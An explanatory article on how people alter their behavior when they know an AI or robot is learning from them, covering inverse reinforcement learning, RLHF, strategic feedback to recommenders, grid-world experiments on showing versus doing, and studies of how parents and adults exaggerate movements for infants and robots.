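# How people change their behavior once they know an AI is learning from them

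## What a learner assumes about the people it learns from

Many machines learn what to do from people. A robot arm can learn a task from someone who performs it, a music service adjusts to the songs its listeners skip, and the companies that build chatbots pay people to pick the better of two answers. A learner is any system that adjusts itself based on what people do or say. Designers usually treat that behavior as a direct sign of what the person wants. But people often know that the learner is there and may act differently because of it, for example by slowing down a movement or holding back a click, so the learner draws conclusions from behavior that it has influenced.

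Designers have AI systems learn from people because the alternative is to write the goal down as a reward function, a rule that defines what a system should aim for by assigning a number to each state or outcome. For chess, the rule can simply assign 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to a draw. Nobody has a comparable rule for scrambling an egg, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) borrows from earlier work on robots.

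### How behavior becomes training data

A demonstrator is a person whose actions the learner observes to learn a task or a goal. If the learner only copies those actions, it has little guidance in situations the demonstrator never faced. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead uses the actions to infer a reward function that would make them sensible. The learner can then use that function to plan its own actions in those situations.

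In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used IRL to improve route suggestions. Their data were trips that travelers had made with the app's navigation running. The learner had to infer from their routes how many extra minutes travelers would accept for a flatter or safer road. Rawat and Rust report that the work used 110 million trips and a reward function with 360 million adjustable numbers, and call it the largest published use of IRL they know of.

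In a made-up example of this inference, a driver can take a short hilly road or a longer flat one. The learner considers two reward functions, one that counts only minutes and one that also penalizes hills. A driver who counts only minutes would take the flat road on 20 percent of trips, by mistake or on a whim, while a driver who dislikes hills would take it on 70 percent. The learner starts with even odds and then sees the driver take the flat road. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this driver dislikes hills rises from 50 percent to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78 percent. A second trip on the flat road raises it to about 92 percent.

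People who give ratings or comparisons judge outputs instead of producing them. A rater scores, ranks or labels outputs, and a paid rater is called an annotator. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says the practical reason for asking people to compare answers is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made chatbots pleasant to use, has three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences by giving each answer a score. Finally, they generate many answers with the first model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

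Lambert's book describes a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to stop overthinking and get some sleep. Another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. If an annotator picks the second reply, training raises its score relative to the first. The usual formula sets the probability that an annotator prefers A to B at 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, annotators choose A about 73 percent of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 percent. If annotators pick the gentler reply often enough, the chatbot becomes gentler with everyone. AI models now supply many of the comparisons that annotators once made, though Lambert reports that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

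Some systems learn from ordinary use, without demonstrators or annotators. A recommender, the software that picks the next song or video, trains on what users did with its earlier picks. Chatbots can learn in a similar way. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, by Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), describes a method that uses users' replies instead of button clicks. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The chatbot answers YES and adds that water is wet, and the user complains. The method runs the same model again with the complaint added to its input and checks how the probability of each word in the original answer has changed.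 Training then makes the words that lost probability rarer and the words that gained it more common.

One model can draw on all of these sources. Anthropic's notice on how it trains its Claude models lists prepared examples of good answers (demonstrations in text), people's ratings, and conversations that users submit as feedback or agree to share.

### The assumption the methods share

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that methods for learning rewards from people have much the same structure. Each treats what a person did as a choice from a set of options and assumes that people are more likely to choose better options. The probability of choosing c is proportional to exp(β · r(c)), where r(c) is the reward of what the choice leads to and β measures how reliably people pick the best option. In a comparison, the options are the two answers on the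 screen, and in a demonstration, they are all the ways the person could have performed the task. Switching a robot off also counts as a choice, because the person could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that its plan was worse than stopping.

The formula contains the options, the reward and an allowance for error, but no term for the learner. It assumes that a person chooses the same way whether nobody is studying the choice or a machine is studying it and will later act on it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) describe the version of this assumption that recommenders rely on. They call it exogenous behavior, which means that a user's reaction depends only on the recommended item, not on the algorithm behind it.

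Actions alone do not settle what a person wants, because they also depend on the person's beliefs, habits and mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) draws on a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that many pairings of a goal with a way of pursuing it fit the same behavior, and that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to find the true one. A chess player who loses every game may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it. The designer therefore has to assume how wants lead to actions, and the simplest assumption is that people act without considering the learner. This is often reasonable. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan mention a self-driving car that learns from watching human drivers, who mostly have no reason to think about what it will conclude. Milli and Dragan expect trouble when the person knows that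 the robot needs to learn.

Cen and colleagues describe a Spotify user who ignores a "guilty pleasure", a song they like, for fear that the service will recommend too many more like it. Suppose the service assumes its listeners skip one in ten of the songs they like and eight in ten of the songs they dislike. Starting from even odds, one skip raises the estimated probability that this listener dislikes the song to 89 percent, and three skips raise it to 99.8 percent. But suppose this listener also skips guilty pleasures eight times in ten. Then a skip is no evidence of whether they dislike the song or like it as a guilty pleasure, and the right estimate stays at 50 percent however many times they skip it.

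The formula's allowance for error does not account for deliberate skips. It covers accidental errors, which vary in direction and tend to cancel out as data accumulate. Deliberate skips all bias the data in the same direction, so more data only make the learner more certain of a wrong conclusion. A mismatch between the learner's model of people and how they behave is called misspecification.

### Reasons for the change, and its forms

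People may act differently around a learner because they want to teach it, not only because they worry about what it will put on tomorrow's playlist. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts cooking a chicken for dinner with showing a beginner how to cook one. The teacher might make sure the beginner sees them wash their hands after handling the raw meat. If the learner were a household robot, the cook might stand at the sink for a full minute to make the washing obvious.

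The cook may be washing for a long time to teach the robot that raw chicken must not touch other food. In that case, the robot should learn that rule, but not that every wash takes a minute. Pedagogic behavior aims to lead the learner to the right inference, even if the task is done less well. Literal behavior aims only to do the task well or to report one's own view.

Or the cook may want to look good. On camera, people may keep to standards that they let slide when alone. This is an observer effect, a change in behavior that comes from knowing somebody is watching, and it can happen even if the cook doesn't care what the robot learns. The minute at the sink is then evidence of what the cook thinks other people approve of. No amount of footage can show whether a robot should adopt the standard people display or the one they keep in private.

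A cook who will eat the robot's dinners next month also has a motive to make the robot scrupulous. Strategic feedback is feedback that a person chooses for its effect on what the learner will do later, and it may inform or mislead the learner. The skipped song is an example. Cen and colleagues call users naive if they give whatever response benefits them most at the moment, and strategic if they consider all the recommendations that will follow. Strategic users act on their beliefs about how the algorithm works, even when those beliefs are wrong. Steering overlaps with teaching, but a teacher wants the learner to end up with an accurate picture, while someone who steers wants a particular result and will accept a false picture to get it.

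Finally, the cook may be trying to please the people who installed the camera. If they mentioned hygiene, the cook may wash for a long time, guessing that this is what they hope to see. This demand effect is a particular worry with annotators, who work from a client's written instructions. Lambert lists whether professional crowd-workers follow the instructions or their own values as an open question in RLHF. If they follow the instructions, the reward model learns the client's taste, or the annotators' guess at it, and the result is labeled human preference.

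The minute at the sink looks the same in all these cases, and one cook can have all of these motives at once. But what the robot should conclude depends on the motive.

An outsider sees only the form the change takes. People exaggerate when they make the informative part of an act larger, slower or more frequent than the task requires, like a cook who washes their hands for a full minute. They simplify when they leave out shortcuts and variations to make the act easier to follow, as when someone who normally uses three pans cooks with one. They perform when they do things they would otherwise skip, such as washing their hands.

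Exaggeration, simplified demonstrations and performances can all mislead a literal learner, which takes people's behavior at face value. Exaggeration makes a preference look stronger than it is. A simplified demonstration teaches only a clean version of the task, so a learner that has watched someone cook with one pan may not know what to do when they use their usual three. A performance teaches the learner a preference that the person does not act on in private. The learner often can't tell from the form why someone changed their behavior. Teachers exaggerate, for example, but so does a viewer who gives a merely dull film one star in order to see fewer like it.

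### How researchers measure the change

In the basic experiment, researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give both the same task, pay and materials, and tell only one group that a system will learn from what they do. If the groups' behavior differs by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to that information because the assignment was random.

On a live platform, people's clicks change their recommendations, which in turn change their later clicks, so researchers can't tell how much of a difference in behavior is a response to the content rather than to beliefs about the algorithm. An experimenter can avoid this problem by fixing the recommended songs or videos in advance and varying only what people believe about the algorithm.

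The two-group comparison shows how much people change their behavior, but not why. People who are told that a system is learning also find out that somebody is watching, and they get a hint of what the study is about. Researchers need more groups to separate these reasons. A group that knows about an observer but not a learner shows how much of the change comes from being watched. Researchers can also compare people who will later be affected by what the system has learned with people who will not. If both groups get the same hints about what the researchers hope to see, but only the people who will be affected change their behavior, a wish to please the researchers is a poor explanation.

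The group that isn't told about the learner is also a weak point. Many people already suspect that the apps they use are learning from them, and some will act on that suspicion in the laboratory. The measured difference between the groups then understates the effect of knowing about the learner.

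## Showing a task versus doing it in a grid of colored tiles

A simple way to run this two-group comparison is to have people move a dot across a small grid on a screen. *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho and colleagues, reports two such experiments, each with 60 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. One group only had to do the task, while the other had to show it to a partner who would learn from watching. Ho and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how people should move if they want an observer to understand them, so the experiments test which steps people change as well as whether they change any.

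### From doing to showing

The model starts with a person who is only doing the task. The person is in a state s (here, the tile the dot is on) and picks an action a, such as a step to the left. Under a reward function R, the probability of that action follows the rule that reward-learning methods already share, known as softmax, with 1/λ in place of β:

P_doing(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a) / λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / λ)

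Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less than immediate ones. The sum covers every action a′ available in that state. The higher λ is, the more erratically the person chooses. If going left is worth 2 points more than going right, the person goes left 88 percent of the time at λ = 1 but only 62 percent of the time at λ = 4.

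A path j is a sequence of states and actions. Its probability, P_doing(j | R), is the product of the probabilities of its steps. An observer who sees the path can use Bayes' rule to work back to the reward function:

P_observing(R | j) = P_doing(j | R) · P(R) / Σ P_doing(j | R′) · P(R′)

P(R) is the probability the observer gave to R before seeing anything, which Ho and colleagues set equal for all reward functions. The sum covers every reward function R′ that the observer considers possible. This observer is a literal learner because it assumes the person was only doing the task.

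A person who is showing the task anticipates this observer and chooses paths by how convincing they are:

P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α

R is the true reward function, which the demonstrator knows, and the sum covers every possible path j′. The exponent α sets how strongly the demonstrator favors convincing paths. At α = 0, every path is equally likely. At α = 1, the demonstrator picks each path in proportion to the probability the observer would give R after seeing it. As α grows, the demonstrator picks the most convincing path more and more often.

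Ho and colleagues illustrate the idea with a teacher who wants to explain even numbers. Someone who draws three even numbers at random from a list, with repeats allowed, is as likely to draw 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a beginner who sees 2, 2, 2 may conclude that "even number" means the number 2. A good example has to fit the concept being taught and also rule out other concepts the learner might have in mind.

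### Two goals and four routes

The smallest case in which showing differs from doing is a grid three tiles wide and two tiles high. The dot starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the possible goals, X and Y, are in the two upper corners. Each goal is two steps away. The outer route to X goes sideways and then up. The inner route goes up and then sideways, so its first step is also a sensible first step toward Y.

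The figures below are illustrative. A doer heading for X usually gets there, slightly prefers the outer route, and sometimes ends up at Y by mistake. The figures for a doer heading for Y mirror these.

| Route | Doer heading for X | Doer heading for Y | Observer's belief in X | Person showing X, at α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer route to X | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Inner route to X | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
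| Inner route to Y | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Outer route to Y | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |

After seeing the outer route to X, the observer's belief that the person is heading for X is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.90. At α = 4, a person showing X chooses each route in proportion to the fourth power of the belief it produces. Those fourth powers are 0.6561, 0.2401, 0.0081 and 0.0001, so the person takes the outer route about 73 percent of the time (0.6561 divided by the sum), compared with 45 percent for a doer. The inner route also ends at X, but a person heading for Y is more likely to take it by mistake.

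At α = 1, the probabilities don't change in this example. The two doers' probabilities add up to 0.50 for every route, so the observer's beliefs are the first column doubled, and scaling them to add up to 1 gives the first column back. But if a doer heading for X took the outer and inner routes equally often, at 0.40 each, a person showing X would take the outer route 44 percent of the time and the inner one 36 percent, even at α = 1.

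Ho and colleagues prove that, in general, the outer route is the better signal if a doer heading for X takes it at least as often as the inner route, and a doer heading for Y who strays to X takes the inner route more often. The demonstrator then prefers the outer route for any α above zero.

### Clearer routes to a goal

The first experiment used a larger grid with three possible goals, marked %, # and &. Each participant played nine rounds, three with each goal. People in the doing group read where the reward was and earned a bonus for reaching it. People in the showing group read an instruction to show their partner where it was. The partner saw their moves but didn't know the location. Their bonus depended on how well the partner did on the task.

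A player could reach & by going all the way right and then up, or up first and then right. More of the moves in the first route would also suit someone heading for #, in the lower right, so the model predicts that people who are showing & will go up first. It makes a similar prediction for %.

One person's data were missing, which left 59 people to analyze. On average across % and &, the showing group took the clearer route in 1.82 of 3 rounds (61 percent) and the doing group in 1.05 (35 percent). The difference is statistically significant (p < .001).

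The change is odd in one respect, because a partner who watches the dot enter the goal knows where the goal is, whatever route the dot took. A conference reviewer of Ho and colleagues' draft asked why the clearer routes were useful, and whether anyone had learned more from them. The experiment measured only the demonstrators, so it can't answer the second question. A clearer route lets a partner guess the goal earlier, and the demonstrators may have intended this. They may also have been following a habit from everyday teaching, where the learner often doesn't see the outcome.

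For #, the model predicts no difference between the groups, but the showing group changed direction more than once in an average of 0.83 of 3 rounds, compared with 0.26 in the doing group (p = .03). Ho and colleagues suggest that people in the showing group zigzagged to signal that they were heading "directly" for #, since a staircase is the closest a dot on a grid can get to a diagonal line. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the other goals because the researchers noticed the pattern in the data before testing it. If the effect is real, people signal their goals in ways the model doesn't capture.

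### Safe and dangerous colors

Reaching a goal shows where it is, but not what the player would have avoided on the way. In the second experiment, demonstrators had to convey a rule that a partner could use on a different grid. White tiles were always worth 0 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which made eight possible reward functions. A yellow tile ended the round, and finishing earned 10 points in all. Each point was worth 2 cents.

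Everyone first practiced on all eight combinations, working out which colors were dangerous and then applying this to a new grid. In the main rounds, both groups read which colors were safe and earned points for their own moves. The showing group also learned that another person would watch them and then play on a separate grid, and that the observer's points would be added to the demonstrator's bonus.

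Ho and colleagues analyzed 58 people after leaving out two with missing data. People in the doing group took efficient routes to the yellow tile. People in the showing group walked through several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles where white ones would have served, and went back and forth between safe colors. On average they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, against 0.10 times in the doing group. (The standard error printed for the showing group, 0.22, doesn't match the reported t-value of 2.82, which would require one about twice as large. The difference is significant either way.)

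The other measures differed less between the groups. After stepping on a first colored tile, people in the showing group made 87 percent of their visits to colored tiles, compared with 82 percent in the doing group. A partner already knows that white tiles are safe, so only visits to colored tiles give the partner new information. Entropy, a measure of how evenly people spread their visits over the colors, was 0.50 in the showing group and 0.39 in the doing group.

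Loops are informative in the model because the observer treats every step as a separate choice. Suppose the observer thinks orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a doer is four times as likely to step onto orange if it is safe. The first step onto orange raises the probability that it is safe from 50 to 80 percent. If the demonstrator steps back onto white, which reveals almost nothing, and then onto orange again, the probability rises to 94 percent. A third step onto orange raises it to 98.5 percent.

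A human observer may reach the same conclusion differently, by realizing that people don't walk in circles to get somewhere. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) predicted that people would take a movement as a message if it was unlikely to serve an outside goal, and especially if it was repetitive. They found support for this in several kinds of test, in communities integrated into the market economy and in ones that are not.

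The two groups earned about the same number of points (p = .80). However, as one of the reviewers pointed out, players lost no points for extra steps, such as loops over safe tiles. The experiment shows that people will take a detour to teach when they lose only a little time, but it can't show how many points they would give up to do so.

Another reviewer asked whether people in the showing group might have just moved more randomly, which would also produce more loops and more varied tiles. Ho and colleagues fitted both models to both groups, setting the doing model's randomness to whatever level best matched the data. The showing model still fitted the showing group better than the doing model did. The showing model has an advantage because it has four adjustable numbers and the doing model has only one. But that can't fully explain the result, since the doing model fitted the doing group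 better.

The fits are less informative about how strongly people favor convincing paths. For the showing group, the best value of α was 1 for five of the eight reward functions and 5, 10 and 20 for the other three. The formula describes the direction of the change in people's paths better than its size.

### What a standard algorithm learned

Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which is a literal learner. It searches for the reward value of each color that makes the observed paths most probable, and these values can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, not just at 0 or −2. Overall, its estimates were closer to the true values when it learned from the showing group's paths than from the doing group's. The same was true of paths generated by the two models.

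So a literal learner can benefit from teaching it doesn't recognize. Exaggeration can mislead such a learner, but it was fairly safe in this setup because Ho and colleagues didn't allow the algorithm to give any color a value above zero. Someone who kept circling over orange tiles could lead the algorithm to infer that orange was harmless, which was true, but never that orange was worth points. Without that cap, a literal learner could have concluded from the loops that people enjoy orange tiles. In most real tasks, nobody can tell the learner in advance which conclusions from exaggerated behavior would be false.

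Whether an algorithm that expects teaching would have learned even more is a separate matter, for which Milli and Dragan later reanalyzed these demonstrations.

### Planning to change a belief

The 2016 formula has a gap, because it ranks paths only by how convincing they are and ignores what they cost the demonstrator. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, closed it by putting teaching and points on the same scale. In their version, each step is worth

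points earned + κ · (observer's belief after the step − observer's belief before it)

The belief is the probability that the observer assigns to the true reward function, and κ is the number of points the demonstrator would give up to raise it from 0 to 1. At κ = 0, the demonstrator is only doing the task. The demonstrator plans ahead as before, but now tracks both the dot's position and what the observer believes, which changes by Bayes' rule after every step.

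If the observer were unsure only about whether the orange tiles are safe, and κ were 10, the first step onto orange would raise the observer's belief from 0.50 to 0.80, which is worth 3 points. The second step would be worth about 1.4 points and the third about 0.4. If each return to orange took away 1 point, the demonstrator would go back once and then head for the goal. This model can therefore explain why people stop repeating themselves. It can also handle games with an element of chance, where the demonstrator can't choose a whole path in advance.

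Ho and colleagues tested the new model on the 2016 data, separately for each of the eight reward functions. It explained the showing group's behavior significantly better than the doing model did for seven of them, and the doing group's behavior significantly better for only one.

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest account of this work. Ho and colleagues describe the 2016 and 2018 papers as preliminary versions of it, and its first experiment has the same design and the same numbers of people as the 2016 one, so it isn't an independent replication. But they fitted the model to each participant separately. The average weight on the observer's belief, which corresponds to κ, was 5.31 in the showing group and 2.55 in the doing group.

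The new data come from 80 people who played a game in which moves did lose them points. Each step took away 1 point and each red tile took away 10, while reaching the goal earned 50. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes threw the player two tiles forward instead of one, which could carry them over a red tile. Strong jumpers did this three times out of four and weak jumpers one time out of four. Everyone knew which kind they had. In the showing group, a partner would watch and then say whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and the demonstrator won or lost 50 points depending on the answer.

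A player can teach a partner whether the jumpers are strong or weak by using them often, so the partner can count how often they work. The player can also take a risk. Suppose the player can either jump over a red tile or walk around it, taking four extra steps. Trying the jump loses 2.5 points on average if the jumper is strong and 7.5 if it is weak, so it makes sense only with a strong jumper. A partner who sees the attempt can infer that the player expected it to work, even if the dot lands on red.

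People used both methods. Those in the showing group made about 0.7 more jumps per round than those in the doing group, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. Ho and colleagues also simulated demonstrators who believed that their partner could count outcomes but not reason about intentions. These demonstrators jumped more than doers but didn't take more risks. The participants' risky jumps therefore suggest that they expected their partner to reason about their intentions.

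This is the best evidence in the series that people plan around what an observer will infer. Taking the risks also lowered their scores on average, which the loops in the earlier game did not. But teaching was still worthwhile, because people gained or lost 50 points depending on their partner's answer. The experiment doesn't show how many points people would give up to teach someone whose success didn't benefit them.

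In the jumper game, the belief-planning model fitted even the doing group better than the doing model did, which the theory doesn't predict. The margin was much smaller than for the showing group. Some people may make their actions readable out of habit. The belief-planning model's extra parameters may also have captured other quirks in how people play.

### Whether it helps to know that someone is showing

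In theory, an observer can learn more from a demonstration if they know it is meant to teach. If the demonstrator carefully visits every orange and cyan tile but skips purple tiles that would have been easy to walk over, that observer has reason to think purple is dangerous. An observer who thinks the demonstrator was just heading for the goal has less reason to think so.

In the 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues showed the 464 recorded demonstrations from the colored-tile experiment to new participants. Each participant watched one demonstration and judged whether each color was safe or dangerous, gaining or losing 5 cents per answer. Half read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them the colors, and the other half did not. The researchers assigned these instructions regardless of whether the demonstrator had been showing or doing the task, so they could measure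 the effect of the instructions separately from the effect of the demonstration.

Demonstrations from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5. The instruction multiplied them by 1.14, an effect that only just reached statistical significance. An observer who would otherwise be right 70 percent of the time would be right about 78 percent of the time with a showing demonstration and about 73 percent with the instruction. On a scale of 0 to 100, confidence rose by 3.3 points with a showing demonstration and by 3.6 points with the instruction. The instruction therefore raised confidence about as much as real teaching did, but raised accuracy much less.

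Ho and colleagues found no significant interaction, meaning no sign that the instruction helped more with demonstrations from the showing group than with those from the doing group, although the theory might suggest it would help most when it was true. Their simulated observers showed a similar pattern. For the human observers, a simpler explanation is that people watched more closely when they thought somebody was trying to tell them something.

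The jumper game's results were clearer. Ho and colleagues had 320 people watch the recorded rounds and judge whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Watching someone from the showing group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer. Knowing that the demonstrator was trying to show them the jumper's strength made no difference to observers' accuracy (p = .90) or confidence. Ho and colleagues point out that these observers chose between only two possibilities, compared with eight in the colored-tile game, so interpreting the demonstrator's intent could add less.

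*Communication in Action* reexamines an earlier study by Butler and Markman that gives some evidence that interpretation matters. An experimenter who was tidying up put a block on some paper clips, and the clips stuck to it. She first said "Look, watch this" to some children and said nothing to others. The children later tried similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds who had heard "watch this" tried harder to pick up clips with them than four-year-olds who had not, but three-year-olds showed no such difference. The four-year-olds who heard the phrase had evidently taken what they saw as a fact about blocks of that kind.

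Across the adult experiments, most of the benefit came from what the demonstrators did, and their partners needed little or no warning that the demonstrators were being helpful. A learner might even be able to detect the teaching. In one simulation by Ho and colleagues, a simulated observer started out not knowing whether a person was showing or doing. By the end of the demonstrations, its estimated probability of showing was about 9 percentage points higher for the showing group than for the doing group in the colored-tile game, and about 17 points higher in the jumper game. These differences are averages over many demonstrations, so a single path may still not reveal whether the person was showing or doing.

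### A willing partner and a short list of possibilities

In all of these experiments, people in the showing group knew that someone would watch, were told to teach, and could earn money if the teaching worked. None of the experiments included demonstrators who knew about an observer but had no reason to teach, so the results can't separate the effect of teaching from the effect of being watched. A demand effect is also likely, since anyone who reads "show your partner" knows what the researchers want. But people could want to please the researchers without knowing which steps to change. The model predicted many of the steps they changed, including the risky jumps, which is harder to attribute to a demand effect.

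The samples were small, with 59 people in the first experiment, 58 in the second and 80 in the jumper game. All were online workers who could earn a few cents more by taking the task seriously. Samples of this size can detect the difference between showing and doing because it is large, but they are less suited to estimating how many people teach this way or how much a typical person exaggerates.

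The short list of possibilities may matter more. Three colors give eight reward functions, and every demonstrator had practiced with all eight before the main rounds, so they knew exactly which possibilities an uninformed partner would be considering. Ten colors would give 1,024 reward functions, and twenty more than a million. Someone teaching a household robot has no such list, and may carefully rule out a mistake the robot wouldn't have made while leaving a more likely one open. The 2018 model assumes that the demonstrator always knows what the observer currently believes, and Ho and colleagues list uncertainty about those beliefs as a question for later work.

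The demonstrators also thought they were teaching another person, whom they could expect to notice a loop, find it strange and ask what it meant. The standard algorithm learned from paths that nobody had chosen with an algorithm in mind. People who know they are teaching a machine might repeat themselves more if they think it is less perceptive than a person, or not loop at all if they think it records everything perfectly.

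## How people exaggerate and simplify for infants and robots

The players in the grid games were teaching an attentive adult, but an infant watching a parent stack cups may not know that there is a task, let alone which of the parent's movements are part of it. A robot with a camera and no knowledge of the task is in much the same position, so roboticists have studied how parents move when they show things to babies.

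### How parents move for infants

Adults speak to babies more slowly than to other adults, at a higher pitch and with more repetition. Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn (2002) looked for a similar change in movement in *Evidence for 'motionese'*. They filmed mothers showing unfamiliar objects either to their own infant or to an adult, and coders rated the films. With infants, the mothers sat closer, were more enthusiastic and interacted more. They also used simpler actions, repeated them more often and made wider movements. Researchers now call this style of movement motionese. The ratings for speed and for punctuation (how sharply one movement is set off from the next) did not differ between the two groups.

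Fathers also change how they demonstrate objects to infants. In *Uncovering the Scope of Infant-Directed Action*, Przednowek (2009) asked 42 mothers and fathers to show two new objects to their infants, aged 11 to 13 months, and to another adult. When showing the objects to infants, mothers changed five of eight rated features and fathers changed three. But a direct comparison of mothers with fathers found few differences, so this gap may be due more to chance than to how fathers teach.

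Rohlfing, Vollmer and colleagues (2022), in *Which "motionese" parameters change with children's age?*, used software to track parents' hands on video instead of relying on ratings, which depend on what a coder notices. Parents of 47 children stacked cups, put blocks on poles and put rings in a box, first for their child and then for an adult. For the youngest and oldest of three age groups, the table shows parents' averages when demonstrating to their child and to an adult.

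| | For infants of 8–11 months | Same parents, for an adult | For children of 24–30 months | Same parents, for an adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of demonstration (seconds) | 13.3 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| Share of time spent pausing | 20% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| Speed of the hand (pixels per second) | 149 | 231 | 163 | 248 |
| Path of the hand, as a multiple of the straight-line distance | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

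Speed and pauses changed most, although Brand and colleagues' coders had seen no difference in speed or punctuation. The difference between a child and an adult audience had an effect size (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) of 0.66 for speed and 0.54 for pauses, but only 0.10 for the length of the path. The two studies used different objects, which may explain part of the disagreement. People watching a film may also not notice that a hand is moving a third more slowly.

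When a parent puts a block on a pole for a young infant, the longer path tends to be a series of straight strokes, with a stop where the direction changes. For an adult, the parent usually carries the block over in one curve. This difference in roundness was gone by the time the children were one to two years old, both in the comparison between age groups and when Rohlfing and colleagues filmed 18 of the parents again about eight months later.

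Rohlfing and colleagues conclude that motionese has two functions. Slow movements and pauses divide the action into steps, and parents keep using them as children grow. Long, wide and angular movements attract attention, and parents mostly use them with the youngest children. The figures for length don't fit this division well. Parents took 2.0 times as long for infants as for adults, and 1.8 times as long for two-year-olds. Parents of older children took less time with both children and adults.

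The idea that wide movements hold attention has better support. Rohlfing and colleagues describe earlier work by Pitsch and colleagues in which parents widened their movements when an infant's gaze strayed in the middle of a step. If the infant looked ahead to the next position during a pause, parents tended to take it as a sign of understanding. Part of the exaggeration in a recording is therefore a response to what that infant was doing at that moment and is unrelated to the cups.

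Two features of the design probably inflate the difference between audiences. Parents always performed for the child first, so they had more practice by the time they performed for the adult. The adults also didn't need to learn how to stack cups. Rohlfing and colleagues acknowledge that they may have compared teaching with not teaching, rather than teaching a child with teaching an adult.

### How people move and speak for robots

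People change their movements for a machine even when it doesn't respond. In *Audience-Contingent Variation in Action Demonstrations for Humans and Computers* (Herberg, Saylor and colleagues, 2008), the audience was only a picture of an adult, a child or a computer. People made wider and more sharply separated movements for the computer than for the human audiences. These adjustments must have come from people's prior guesses about what a computer can perceive.

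A robot that appears to look around adds to the effect. In 2009, Vollmer, Lohan and others compared demonstrations for adults, for infants and for a simulated robot that looked at whatever stood out in its view. People moved their hands more slowly for infants than for adults, and more slowly still for the robot. People also speak differently to infants and robots. *Mindful tutors* (Fischer, Foth and colleagues, 2011) compared parents explaining objects to infants who could not yet talk with people explaining the same objects to a simulated robot, and found considerable differences on almost every measure. A designer who expects people to treat a robot like a baby will correctly predict the direction of some changes but not their size, and may be entirely wrong about speech.

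*Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014) tested how much the robot's own behavior matters. In the study, 59 adults with almost no experience of robots taught eight everyday actions to a full-size humanoid. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the robot. The first followed the object with its gaze or looked ahead to where the object would end up, the second shifted its gaze at random between several places, and the third kept its gaze fixed.

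People moved the object at an average of 0.24 meters per second and took 9.0 seconds when the robot followed it with its gaze, compared with 0.32 meters per second and 6.7 seconds when the robot stared. When the robot's gaze was random, they averaged 0.28 meters per second and 8.9 seconds, neither significantly different from the averages for the robot that followed the object. The pauses, range and roundness of their movements were about the same in all three groups.

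So the robot did not have to look as if it understood. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that even random glances open a channel of communication. But only the timing of the glances was random. The researchers modeled the robot's gaze on toddlers watching a demonstration, and 88 percent of the glances went to the object, the object's starting point or its destination. A robot that looked away from the demonstration might have had much less effect.

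A robot's past performance also affects how people speak to it. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, people talked to a robotic dinosaur as it chose which toy buildings to knock down, and both what they said and how they said it varied with how well it had done so far. They also started talking before it had finished an action and used intensely emotional tones unprompted. Two recordings of the same person teaching the same task can therefore differ because the learner improved in between.

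### Content and emphasis

A demonstration for a learner combines the content the learner should reproduce with emphasis the teacher adds so that the learner will notice it. *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants' attention, learning, and exploration* points out that this is odd, because parents show infants a different version of the action from the one they want them to learn.

Nagai and Rohlfing (2009), in *Computational Analysis of Motionese Toward Scaffolding Robot Action Learning*, filmed 15 parents putting a green, a yellow and a red cup into a blue one, first for their infant and then for their spouse. For the infant, some parents tapped the green cup on the tray before they began. Many held still before the first move and after the last. They also stopped with a cup in the air to talk to the infant, often just before putting it into another.

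If a robot copies the movement of the parent's hand, it will tap the green cup, stop in midair and hold still at the end. At the average pace that Rohlfing and colleagues measured for parents showing the youngest infants, it will take about 13 seconds and be motionless for nearly 3 of them. A parent stacking for an adult takes less than 7 seconds and pauses for under half a second in total. The robot will have learned the slow pace and pauses of someone teaching a baby, which are of no use to a person who wants the dishes put away.

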